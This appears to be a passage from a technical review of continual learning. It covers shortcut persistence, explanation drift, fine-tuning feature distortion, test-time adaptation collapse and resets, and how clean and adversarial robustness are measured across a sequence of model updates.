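These results provide little evidence about the effect of protection against forgetting, because fine-tuning, which has no such protection, responded to the patch almost exactly as EWC did. The first phase of training probably accounts for most of the difference from the scratch network.

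Gu and Shi's text contradicts their table in several places. In one passage, they give an average performance deficit of −0.11 for the continual learners, which would mean that these learners beat the scratch network. They also write that covering the patch helped every network, although the scratch network got worse, and they describe relative reliance as slightly positive, although every value in the table is negative. In the abstract they call the findings consistent with shortcut-induced rigidity, but in the discussion they conclude the opposite. The table is more reliable than the text because its figures agree with one another and with the definitions.

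The black square is another problem because it introduces a distribution shift of its own. The networks hadn't trained on images with black squares, so the change in accuracy combines the effects of removing the patch and adding the square. Testing on the original images would avoid this. Adding black squares to images from the two superclasses without patches would also show how much the squares alone affect accuracy.

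The patch was a weak shortcut. Both patched superclasses had the same patch, so it could distinguish them from the other two but not from each other. Gu and Shi put chance accuracy at 50%, which is correct only if the network chooses between the two patched superclasses, and in that case the patch gives no information about the answer.

### Explanation drift and concept steering

A network can stay accurate on an old task while changing which parts of an image it relies on. It might recognise a bird by its beak and later by the leaves behind it. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) discusses this problem, known as explanation drift. Researchers look for it with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction.

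One earlier method, RRR, stores a saliency map with each image in the replay buffer and penalises the network if its map for that image later changes. This works well if the original map was good, but if the network was already relying on the leaves, the penalty helps preserve that reliance. Elisha and colleagues call this a "self-referential drift loop".

Their own method, C³L, gets its targets from outside the network:

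1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visual features of each class, such as "curved beak".
2. SAM 3, a model that outlines things in an image from a written description, marks these features in the stored images.
3. During later tasks, a concept loss pushes the network to give the marked regions more relevance.
4. A stability loss discourages changes in the pattern of relevance across the background, but allows its total amount to fall.

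The method penalises the background's total relevance only indirectly, relying on the fact that relevance scores sum to approximately the network's output score for the class. If that score is $f$ and the marked regions receive a share $\rho$, the background receives about $f(1-\rho)$. In a test on bird photographs, the marked regions' share rose from 0.52 after the first task to 0.72 after the tenth, while the background's share fell from 0.46 to 0.28.

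The background's share falls almost automatically when the other share rises, because the two add up to about 1. A smaller share doesn't guarantee that the background contributes less in absolute terms. If the output score stayed at 10, the background's contribution would fall from 4.6 to 2.8, but if the score rose from 10 to 18, it would increase to about 5.0.

Elisha and colleagues compared C³L with two methods that use saliency maps for replay, RRR and EPR, and with two debiasing methods, BGS and BiasPruner. Fitzpatrick17k contains photographs of 114 skin conditions, and the possible shortcut is skin tone. In ImageNet-100C, the shortcut is random noise added mostly to images of one class. The last column shows how much the highlighted part of a bird photograph overlaps with the bird.

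| Method | Accuracy on skin conditions (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-100C (%) | Overlap with the bird (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 38.69 | 31.49 | 52.59 |
| EPR | 40.58 | 32.97 | 53.83 |
| BGS | 56.85 | 51.39 | 49.65 |
| BiasPruner | 58.13 | 48.52 | 50.24 |
| C³L | 60.47 | 64.19 | 58.77 |

The debiasing methods were far more accurate than the saliency methods on the two biased datasets but slightly worse at highlighting the bird. Highlighting the right part of an image is evidently different from ignoring a shortcut. C³L scored best on all three tests, though Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that its better overlap is partly expected because they trained it to concentrate on parts of the object.

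The skin result is weak evidence of lower bias because it gives only overall accuracy. About 13% of the images in the dataset show the two darkest of six skin types. If the test images have the same proportions, a gain of 4 points on the other 87% and a loss of 9 points on darker skin would still raise overall accuracy by about 2.3 points, which is C³L's lead over BiasPruner. Reporting accuracy separately for each skin type would show whether the gap between them had narrowed.

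Skin tone and image noise also occupy the same pixels as the features that the network should use. Steering the network's attention to the right patch of skin doesn't prevent it from basing its diagnosis on the tone, so some of C³L's advantage on these datasets may come from better learning in general.

Unlike the other methods, C³L also has information about where the important parts of each object are. This information appears to matter more than the particular models that supply it. On a dataset whose creators supplied part outlines, a version of C³L without GPT-4o-mini or SAM 3 reached 58.83%, close to the full method's 59.12% and above EPR's 52.65%. For medical images, a developer would need reliable descriptions and outlines of the signs of each disease, which may be hard to get.

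C³L doesn't fully remove an early shortcut. Its stability loss uses the network's own saliency map, so if the network already relied on something in the background, that reliance remains in a weaker form. Elisha and colleagues don't introduce a shortcut in only the first task and track it through later ones. They also don't isolate the drift loop experimentally, though it is a plausible reason for RRR's weaker results.

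### Where persistence is still an assumption

The strongest evidence that shortcuts persist comes from experiments with an artificial colour bias and later tasks in which colour was uninformative. In practice, a correlation can also reverse, for example if a mark on X-rays is more common among sick patients at one hospital and among healthy patients at the next. A network without protection against forgetting might reverse its rule, as in the example of squares and circles, while one with strong protection might keep applying the old rule. None of these experiments was designed to reverse a shortcut from the first task, so it remains unclear how much contrary evidence a protected network needs to abandon one.

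A direct test would train two networks on data from the same sequence of hospitals. In the first hospital's data, the mark would be linked to disease for one network and unrelated to it for the other. After each update, the researchers would add the mark to test images or remove it, and count how many diagnoses changed. Repeating this with fine-tuning, EWC and replay would separate the effect of early training from the effect of protecting what was learned.

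This only works for a shortcut that someone already suspects. For unknown shortcuts, Gu and Shi suggest covering the 2% to 5% of pixels that most affect a prediction, then comparing the result with that of covering an equal area chosen at random. A large difference shows that those pixels matter, but a person still has to judge whether they show a symptom or a hospital's mark. This check is best done before the first update, because any method that keeps an updated network close to the original, even one with a mathematical proof, can also preserve the original's shortcuts.

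## What happens to an updated model when its inputs shift?

Inputs often shift without an attacker causing it. A hospital's patients get older, snow covers road markings, or a company starts using its system in another country. Developers may respond by updating the model, but an update that suits the current data can make the model less robust to the next change.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

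Many developers start from a pretrained network, which has already learned general features from a large dataset, and fine-tune it by training all its weights on their own data. Linear probing, a more cautious method, trains only the last layer, known as the head, and leaves the features unchanged. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts. In one, networks that had learned to classify satellite images of North America were tested on images of Africa and Europe.

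| Method | Average accuracy on the training distribution (%) | Average accuracy on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning was about 2 points better than linear probing on familiar data but 7 points worse on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues argue that this happens because fine-tuning changes the features only in the directions in which the training data vary, while the head adjusts to the changed features.

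A network with one feature is enough to show the effect. Its output is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $v$ is the head, and the correct output is always $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained feature is already ideal, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The head starts at $v = 0$, and $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data.

Linear probing moves $v$ to 1, and the network is then right on every input. Fine-tuning changes both $v$ and $b_1$. If the steps are very small, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$, whose product is 1. Training on these data doesn't change $b_2$, which stays at 1. The network now fits the training data perfectly, but for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it outputs 0.79 when the right answer is 1. Stopping early doesn't help, because this output climbs from 0 during training and never gets past 0.79.

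Training the head first solves the problem in this example, because once $v = 1$ the error is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. In the real networks, this two-step method gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of data. On a set of animal photographs, it moved the features about 6% as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

Kumar and colleagues also checked the mechanism in deep networks, with weaker results. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar animal photographs further than those of shifted ones, but only by about 13%. Early stopping also behaved as predicted. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

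Fine-tuning sometimes works better than freezing the features. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal photographs and linear probing scored 66%. Fine-tuning also did about 10 points better on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10. Freezing helps only when the features are good and the shift is large.

These experiments involved a single update. In class-incremental learning, every new class adds untrained weights to the head, so a developer would probably have to train the head first at each update. The distances also don't show which features moved, so we can't tell from them whether fine-tuning made the networks rely more on fragile features or on shortcuts.

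### Averaging old and new weights

Another remedy is to fine-tune the network and then move partway back towards the old weights:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Kumar and colleagues cite work by Wortsman and colleagues, who averaged a fine-tuned model with one that could already do the task without fine-tuning. They found that this reduced the trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data.

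Averaging two networks' weights is different from averaging their outputs, and can give much worse results. Suppose a network has two hidden units that compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and it outputs the first minus the second, which equals $x$. Swapping the two units gives a network with different weights and the same output. But averaging the weights of these two networks makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for every $x$.

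Averaging a model's old and new weights works best when the two sets are aligned. In *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging*, Sokar, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) encourage the new weights to stay aligned with the old ones during training, then merge the two after each task. They report less forgetting and better generalisation in large models that handle both images and text.

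Over a long sequence of updates, it matters which old model goes into the average. Averaging each updated model equally with the previous version reduces the original model's direct share to about 3% after five updates. Averaging with the original every time keeps its share at half, but limits how much the model can learn.

### Retention in familiar scenes only

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* tested repeated updates to Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The model learned four sequences of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers stored 1,000 frames from each task, and replayed frames made up half of every later training batch. After each update, they tested the model on all the tasks learned so far, both in familiar scenes and under seven kinds of change, including new lighting, camera positions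 and wording.

| Task sequence | Average drop in success, familiar scenes (points) | Average drop in success, changed scenes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 |

The drops are relative to the model's success just after it learned each task, and a negative value means that success improved. The robot forgot almost nothing in familiar scenes, but in changed scenes its success often fell to about zero after one or two further tasks. Success on LIBERO-10 also fell nearly to zero, so its smaller drop must reflect a low starting point rather than better retention.

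The researchers then looked for the cause with linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity, such as an object's position, from a network's internal features. Probes trained on familiar scenes did badly on changed ones, but probes trained on changed scenes recovered much of the information. The network apparently still encodes objects' positions, but in a form that its later parts, adapted to familiar scenes, can't use. This resembles the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues describe between a head and the features of shifted data. The image-processing part changed little, and the part that produces the arm movements changed the most.

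Replay may have contributed to the loss, since every stored frame came from a familiar scene. Storing frames with varied lighting and camera positions would test this. The results come from one model and one training run, and the analysis of the model's features is correlational.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot models trained on one task after another by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of demonstrations, stayed stable when the environment or the task order changed. Those experiments varied the conditions of the training sequence, so they don't contradict the Pi0 result, which concerns old tasks in scenes the robot never trained on.

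For models that match images to text, researchers often test an updated model on datasets it hasn't trained on yet. In *Enhancing Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Prefix Weighting* (2026), five methods trained on 11 datasets in sequence averaged between 64.2% and 65.9% on this test. The method with the highest accuracy across all stages, 76.4%, did not score highest on untrained datasets. These scores measure how much general ability survives, but not whether the model can still do a learned task when the inputs change. For language models, the AdvCL experiment used a sequence of six tasks but tested the model with attacks rather than natural changes such as new topics or writing styles.

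Kalb (2024), in *Principles of Catastrophic Forgetting for Continual Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving*, studied forgetting in networks that label every pixel of a road scene. When conditions changed but the classes stayed the same, forgetting often came from changes to low-level features in the layers nearest the input. When new classes were added, forgetting mainly affected the layers nearest the output.

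Kalb also found that strong image distortions during training, or extensive pretraining, greatly reduced forgetting because the network could reuse its features for later tasks. This supports a link between general features and retention better than the experiments with robustified images do. However, a feature that works in many road conditions may still be easy to attack.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs

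A deployed model usually gets no correct answers to learn from. Test-time adaptation lets it adjust using only its inputs, and continual test-time adaptation lets it keep adjusting as conditions change.

The mildest kind of update recalculates the averages and variances that a network uses to normalise its internal signals, separately for each batch of images. Nothing carries over from one batch to the next, so errors can't build up. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on a stream of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. It raised accuracy from 34.1% to 42.6% at the easiest of three difficulty levels, and from 17.3% to 27.9% at the middle level.

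Other methods change the model's weights. Tent, an early and influential one, makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts. A small example shows that this can ruin a classifier that hasn't yet made a mistake.

Suppose a classifier gives each vehicle a score $z$, where a positive score means "truck" and a negative one means "bus". Its probability of "truck" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In clear weather, every truck scores 1 and every bus scores −1. Fog adds 0.4 to every score, giving 1.4 and −0.6, so the classifier still labels every vehicle correctly. Adaptation can change a single offset, which the classifier adds to every score.

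1. Making a prediction more confident pushes the offset by an amount proportional to $z\,p(1-p)$. Each truck pushes it up by 0.22, and each bus pushes it down by 0.14.
2. With equal numbers of trucks and buses, the offset rises.
3. Once the offset passes 0.6, the buses have positive scores. The classifier calls them trucks, and they now push the offset up as well.
4. The offset keeps growing. After it passes 1, the classifier calls every vehicle a truck even when the fog has lifted.

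The frozen classifier would have been right throughout, while the adapted one ends up right half the time. Press and colleagues say a model has collapsed when it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation. On their easiest level, Tent's accuracy was 3.9%, compared with 34.1% for the frozen network.

### Why averaging the teacher only delays collapse

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, a method with two safeguards. The model learns from the predictions of a teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the model's own. CoTTA also restores a small random share of the model's weights to their original values at every step. It still collapsed in Press and colleagues' test, scoring 14.9% at the easiest level.

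Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why an averaged teacher fails in the long run. After each batch $n$, its weights become

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n ,$$

usually with $\beta = 0.999$. The direct share of the original weights is $\beta^n$, which is about 37% after 1,000 batches and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors. It gives worse labels, which make the next student worse, and that student goes into the average too.

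Setting $\beta = 1$ keeps the teacher fixed. The student can still improve, because it must match the teacher's predictions across differently altered versions of each image. The table gives the student's accuracy when it learns only by matching the teacher's predictions.

| Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass (%) | ImageNet-C, 20 passes (%) | Press and colleagues' stream (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
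| Averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |

After one pass through the corrupted images, the two teachers looked almost equally good, so a short test would have missed the collapse. Sójka and colleagues also counted negative flips, which are images that the original model got right and the adapted model got wrong. The rate of negative flips rose over time in most experiments with averaged teachers, but stayed steady with fixed ones.

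A fixed teacher can also lower a model's score, depending on the batch size. With batches of 64 images, the full CoTTA method scored 52.8% over 20 passes, but only 35.4% with a fixed teacher. With batches of 10, the full method scored 3.8% and the fixed-teacher version scored 27.6%.

Small batches were a problem for most methods on more natural shifts. Sójka and colleagues compared 14 methods on a test where networks trained on photographs had to recognise objects in other styles, such as paintings. The frozen network scored 54.7%, and only 3 of the 14 methods did better with batches of 10.

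### When and where to reset

Press and colleagues' remedy, RDumb, returns the model to its original weights every 1,000 batches. It reached 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% accuracy at their three levels, more than any other method they tested. With batches of 64, it also had the highest average accuracy over the five long tests in Sójka and colleagues' later comparison.

A fixed schedule can discard useful learning or let errors build up for too long. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore reset the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch they compute

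$$C = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c ,$$

where $\hat p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ based on the batch's average scores. With two classes, an even split gives −0.69 and a 90–10 split gives −0.33. If the running average were −0.6, a value of −0.33 would trigger a reset.

The method resets the layers nearest the output first, because label errors tend to corrupt those first. It resets more layers when $C$ is further above its average, then uses a penalty like EWC's to recover weights that mattered earlier. The results below are for the same kind of image stream. ETA is a version of Tent that ignores unreliable and repetitive images, and ROID keeps averaging the current weights with the original ones.

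| Method | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| CoTTA | 17.50 | 9.83 | 1.52 |
| ETA | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 |
| ETA with periodic resets | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

Adaptive resets gave the best results at each level, but a model that is right 22% of the time is too inaccurate for any important use. Periodic resets helped ROID much less than ETA because ROID already prevented most of the collapse by averaging its weights with the original ones.

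A surge in one disease would also concentrate a diagnostic model's predictions and could trigger a needless reset. Lim and colleagues found that extra resets improved accuracy in their test, so a needless one may do little harm. Resetting the output layers first may work less well when the damage is near the input, as in Kalb's driving networks.

### Gradual, abrupt and recurring change

How much forgetting matters depends on whether the old conditions will return. If dust slowly builds up on a lens that no one can clean, the model has little use for its old skill with clear images. Small, frequent updates suit gradual change, as long as they keep the model close to its original weights. Test streams for gradual change need to be long, because ETA looked stable on a shorter test with abrupt changes but collapsed on a longer one with gradual changes.

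An abrupt change, such as a new scanner, makes recent adjustments obsolete. A reset helps if it comes at the right moment, which a fixed schedule can't ensure. When Lim and colleagues randomized how long each condition lasted at the hard level, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.51% to 15.99%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.56%. A hospital usually knows when a new scanner will arrive, so it can also collect labelled images and update the model before using it on patients.

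Seasons and other recurring conditions favour methods that retain what they learned. Lim and colleagues repeated a cycle of four corruptions 20 times. ROID's accuracy rose from 35.66% in the first cycle to 42.96% in the last with adaptive resets, but only from 35.60% to 35.75% with periodic resets. When the cycle consisted of different image styles instead, accuracy with adaptive resets rose only from 46.13% to 46.32%.

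### Freezing, updating or retraining

A better frozen model can be more accurate than an older model that adapts. In Lim and colleagues' tests, a frozen vision transformer scored 54.92% at the easy level, while the older network with adaptive resets scored 51.41%. At the hard level, the frozen transformer scored only 14.83%. Adding adaptive resets raised the transformer's accuracy to 61.48% at the easy level and 28.09% at the hard level.

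The image streams are artificial, so benchmarks with real dates are an important check. *Wild-Time* (2022) has six tasks from five datasets, including old yearbook portraits, news articles and intensive-care patient records. All 13 approaches it compares, including EWC and other continual learning methods, did much worse on data from a shifted period, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses CLEAR, which orders photographs from 2004 to 2014 into ten yearly tasks with about 109,000 images each. Researchers can use it to test whether a model learns a new year without forgetting earlier ones.

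In a heart-scan experiment, Perkonigg and colleagues compared a frozen network with continued training and full retraining. Full retraining, which needs the old images, beat the frozen network on both the newest scanner and the GE scanner. Continued training beat the frozen network on the newest scanner but did worse than it on the GE scanner.

Sometimes a frozen model needs little more than a new threshold, as in the London mammography trial. Developers should therefore reset the frozen model's threshold before comparing any update with it. Otherwise, they might credit the update with fixing a problem that didn't require new weights.

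Accuracy on shifted data doesn't reveal which features a model uses. A shortcut learned at one hospital may happen to work at another, and the updated model would then look robust. Test-time adaptation could strengthen such a shortcut, because the model trains on its own confident predictions, including those based on the shortcut. The adaptation studies measured accuracy, collapse and negative flips, but they didn't add or remove a known shortcut as the model adapted. Lee and colleagues' test, which switches images between colour and greyscale, would be easy to repeat after every few thousand batches.

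## How is robustness measured across a sequence of updates?

An update can leave a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged and still destroy most of its resistance to attack. To detect this, researchers have to test the model on every earlier task after each update, with both ordinary and altered inputs.

### The accuracy matrix

After update $t$, the researcher tests the model on held-out data from each task $i$ that it has learned so far and records the accuracy, $R_{t,i}$. The results fill a triangular table, the accuracy matrix, with one row per update and one column per task. After $T$ tasks, the average accuracy is

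$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i},$$

backward transfer is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big),$$

and forgetting is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{t\ge i}R_{t,i}-R_{T,i}\Big).$$

Backward transfer compares a model's final score on a task with its score right after learning that task. Forgetting compares the final score with the model's best score on the task at any point.

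To measure robustness, the researcher computes new perturbations of the same test images against the model after each update and records the accuracy on the attacked images in a second matrix. The same formulas apply to this matrix. Ru and colleagues computed average accuracy and backward transfer this way on both clean and attacked data.

Here is an invented example with three tasks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

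| After update | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 / 60 | – | – |
| 2 | 88 / 35 | 94 / 58 | – |
| 3 | 84 / 15 | 90 / 33 | 93 / 57 |

The final clean average is $(84+90+93)/3 = 89\%$, and clean forgetting is $(11+4)/2 = 7.5$ points. The final robust average is $(15+33+57)/3 = 35\%$, and robust forgetting is $(45+25)/2 = 35$ points. Backward transfer is the negative of forgetting here, −7.5 points for clean accuracy and −35 for robust accuracy, because every score was at its best right after the model learned the task. The model has lost three-quarters of its robust accuracy on task 1, but someone who saw only the clean scores would think the updates had done little harm.

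Some loss of robust accuracy is unavoidable when clean accuracy falls, since a model that gets the original image wrong will usually get the attacked one wrong too. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly corrects for this. On task 1, the model at first withstood the attack on 63% of the images it could classify (60/95), but by the end on only 18% (15/84), so forgetting the task explains little of the loss. A model that gets only the easiest images right may look robust on the corrected score, so it should be reported alongside robust accuracy.

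A low forgetting score can also mean that the model learned little in the first place. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out that a method can have high backward transfer but a poor final score if it holds back learning of the current task.

### One name, several formulas

Studies define these terms differently. Suppose a model scores 60% on a task right after learning it, 70% after the next update and 65% at the end, which can happen when replay improves an old task. Backward transfer is +5 points. Forgetting is also 5 points by the formula above, which *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* uses too. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a malware-detection paper, defines forgetting as the size of any negative backward transfer, so here it would be zero.

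The difference can be much larger. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) defines "backward transfer" as the average of all the entries below the diagonal, which gives +87.3% on clean images in the invented example, compared with −7.5 points under the usual definition. It also defines accuracy as the average of every entry on or below the diagonal. This would raise the robust average from 35% to 43%, because it includes the scores of versions no longer in use. Readers can therefore compare two studies' figures only if both state their formulas.

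### Which version does the attacker have?

The robust matrix assumes that the attacker can compute attacks on the current model. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues published an early study of this situation, *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which first appeared in 2022. They attacked eight continual learning methods on handwritten digits with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that causes an error. They concluded that an attacker could make a model mistake any class for any other, and that older tasks were more vulnerable than recent ones.

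The numbers in that study, captioned as reductions in accuracy, are hard to interpret. For EWC in the task-incremental setting, the Carlini-Wagner figure is 98.5%, the same as the clean accuracy, so the attack would have reduced accuracy to zero. For iCaRL in the class-incremental setting, the figure is 0.1% and clean accuracy is 90.4%, so the attack would have had almost no effect, which contradicts the study's conclusion. The 0.1% makes more sense as the accuracy that remained after the attack, but then the 98.5% would mean that the attack did nothing to EWC. The study is reasonable evidence that continual learners are vulnerable, but not of how vulnerability differs between settings.

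An attacker may have only an old version of the model, as in Kim and Lee's experiments. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled their final model on Split-CIFAR100, with ten versions and perturbations of 8/255. It counts only images that the final model classified correctly before the attack. All four methods store old examples.

| Method | PGD: version 1 → version 9 → final version (%) | AutoAttack: version 1 → version 9 → final version (%) |
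|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.2 → 85.7 → 89.1 | 64.8 → 66.3 → 92.8 |
| GDumb | 70.6 → 98.0 → 94.4 | 11.0 → 72.7 → 96.8 |
| ER-ACE | 84.0 → 79.6 → 82.1 | 44.3 → 48.7 → 86.2 |
| ER-AML | 73.6 → 73.7 → 78.3 | 27.3 → 37.5 → 83.5 |

PGD attacks computed nine updates earlier still fooled the final model on at least 70% of these images. AutoAttack was stronger than PGD when computed on the final model, but much weaker when computed on an old one. This may be because AutoAttack stops at the first example that fools the version it is attacking, and that example may be only just across that version's decision boundary. A developer who used only AutoAttack, usually the stricter test, would badly underestimate the danger from old versions.

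The table is less useful for judging how quickly an old attack loses its effect, because each version was attacked only on the classes it had learned. The number of classes covered therefore rises from ten for version 1 to 100 for the final version. Testing every attack on the first ten classes would remove this difference.

On Split-MNIST with iCaRL, PGD attacks computed on version 4 fooled version 5 in 94.1% of cases, while attacks computed on version 5 fooled version 4 in 84.3%. Similarity between the versions doesn't fully explain these results, and Kim and Lee attribute the difference to a gradual decline in robustness. As the model learned more classes, its loss became more sensitive to small changes in the input.

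Two defences can swap rank when they are tested with attacks computed on a separate model instead of the defended model itself. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) studied a network that learns by sorting inputs into explicit categories and normally sees each example only once. One of their defences trained the network on attacks computed in advance against a fixed, earlier version of it. They tested the final model with attacks computed on an unrelated network and on the final model itself. The scores are averages over perturbation sizes from 0.05 to 0.35, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

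| Dataset and training | Accuracy under attacks from another network (%) | Accuracy under attacks on the final model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| USPS digits, ordinary | 48.4 | 21.7 |
| USPS digits, with the defence | 63.8 | 12.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 79.8 | 24.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with the defence | 82.1 | 14.9 |

The defence seems to help in the middle column and clearly does harm in the last. Cairns and colleagues attribute this to training, which they say moved the decision boundaries so that the stored attacks no longer matched the model's weaknesses. Their network is unusual and the images are simple, but the same mismatch could arise in any model that changes after someone computes the attacks.

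They also list four checks on whether an attack is working. A one-step attack should succeed at least sometimes, and an attack with many steps should do at least as well. Attacks computed on the model itself should be at least as strong as attacks transferred from another model. Accuracy should fall smoothly as perturbations grow. A failed check can indicate gradient obfuscation, in which the attack follows useless gradients. In Kim and Lee's results for ER-ACE, PGD attacks computed on version 1 did slightly better than those computed on the final version, but the test images differed, which could explain the result.

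### Severity and the worst task

The ranking of defences can also depend on the size of the perturbation. On the USPS digits, Cairns and colleagues compared a defence that computes new attacks throughout training with one that starts with weak attacks and moves on to stronger ones. The first defence was more accurate at a perturbation size of 0.30, with 10.6% against 5.4%, but less accurate when averaged over all sizes, with 25.9% against 28.2%.

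The same can happen with blur, noise and other corruptions. Suppose a model's accuracy at five increasing levels of severity is 90, 85, 78, 66 and 50% before an update and 92, 88, 80, 62 and 35% afterwards. Accuracy rises by 2 points at the mildest level and falls by 15 at the most severe, but the average falls by only 2.4. The importance of each result depends on how corrupted the images are in use, so a study should report accuracy at every level.

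Averages over tasks can similarly obscure low robustness on a single task. In the invented matrix, final robust accuracy averages 35% across tasks but is 15% on task 1. If each task is a different hospital, the model is much less robust for patients at the first hospital than the average suggests.

### What happens during an update

The matrix records accuracy only at the end of each task, and a model can fail badly in between. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they called the stability gap.

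To measure it, they take the lowest accuracy that each old task reached at any step after the model had learned it, and average these minimums over the old tasks. In one experiment, a network with replay learned the 100 classes of Split-MiniImagenet in 20 tasks. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but its average minimum was 0.5%. They also define a worst-case accuracy, which combines this minimum with the accuracy on the newest task:

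$$\tfrac{1}{k}\times(\text{accuracy on task } k) + \big(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\big)\times(\text{average minimum on earlier tasks}).$$

With $k = 20$, this came to 4.1%. The tasks may have reached their lowest points at different steps, so the network wasn't necessarily this bad at all of them at once.

The result depends on how often the model is tested. The average minimum was 0.5% with a test after every step, 1.4% with a test every 10 steps, 3.1% every 100 and 3.6% every 1,000. Even infrequent tests would have found most of the problem here, with a small fraction of the testing.

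Larger shifts between tasks caused larger drops in accuracy. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in three tasks, rotating the images further each time. When they increased the rotation per task from 10 to 80 degrees, the final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

They attribute the gap to a lack of resistance at the start of a new task. The network has already fitted the old examples in its buffer, so their gradients are close to zero and the first updates come almost entirely from the new data. Once these updates have damaged performance on the old tasks, the gradients from the buffer grow and the network relearns those tasks. EWC has the same weakness because its penalty pushes a weight back with a force of $F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)$, which is zero until the weight has moved. If $F_i = 10$ and the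 new task pushes with a force of 1, the penalty doesn't balance the push until the weight has moved by 0.1.

This explanation is less convincing for GEM, a method that adjusts each update to avoid raising the loss on stored examples. That adjustment should have reduced the gap, but on Split-MNIST GEM had a larger gap than ordinary replay, and De Lange and colleagues only partly explain why.

Missing old data can't be the whole cause either, because Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, report that the gap persists when the network trains on all the old and new data together. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the gap in systems that learn from rewards. Introducing the new task gradually may help. *Loss Smoothing for Stable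 Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) substantially reduced the drop by giving new examples zero weight in the loss at first and increasing that weight over time.

The gap is dangerous mainly when a model stays in use while it trains. If a hospital updates a copy and switches to it only after testing, no patient is exposed to the intermediate versions. For a model that learns while in use, minimum robust accuracy matters as well as minimum clean accuracy. Attacking a small, fixed set of old images every hundred training steps or so would give a rough estimate of minimum robust accuracy.

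### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model's accuracy can drop even when it retains the knowledge it was tested on. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts about invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. A language model was first trained on the facts for 100,000 of these people and on answering questions about them. It was then trained on the facts for 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this second round of training, its accuracy on questions about the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

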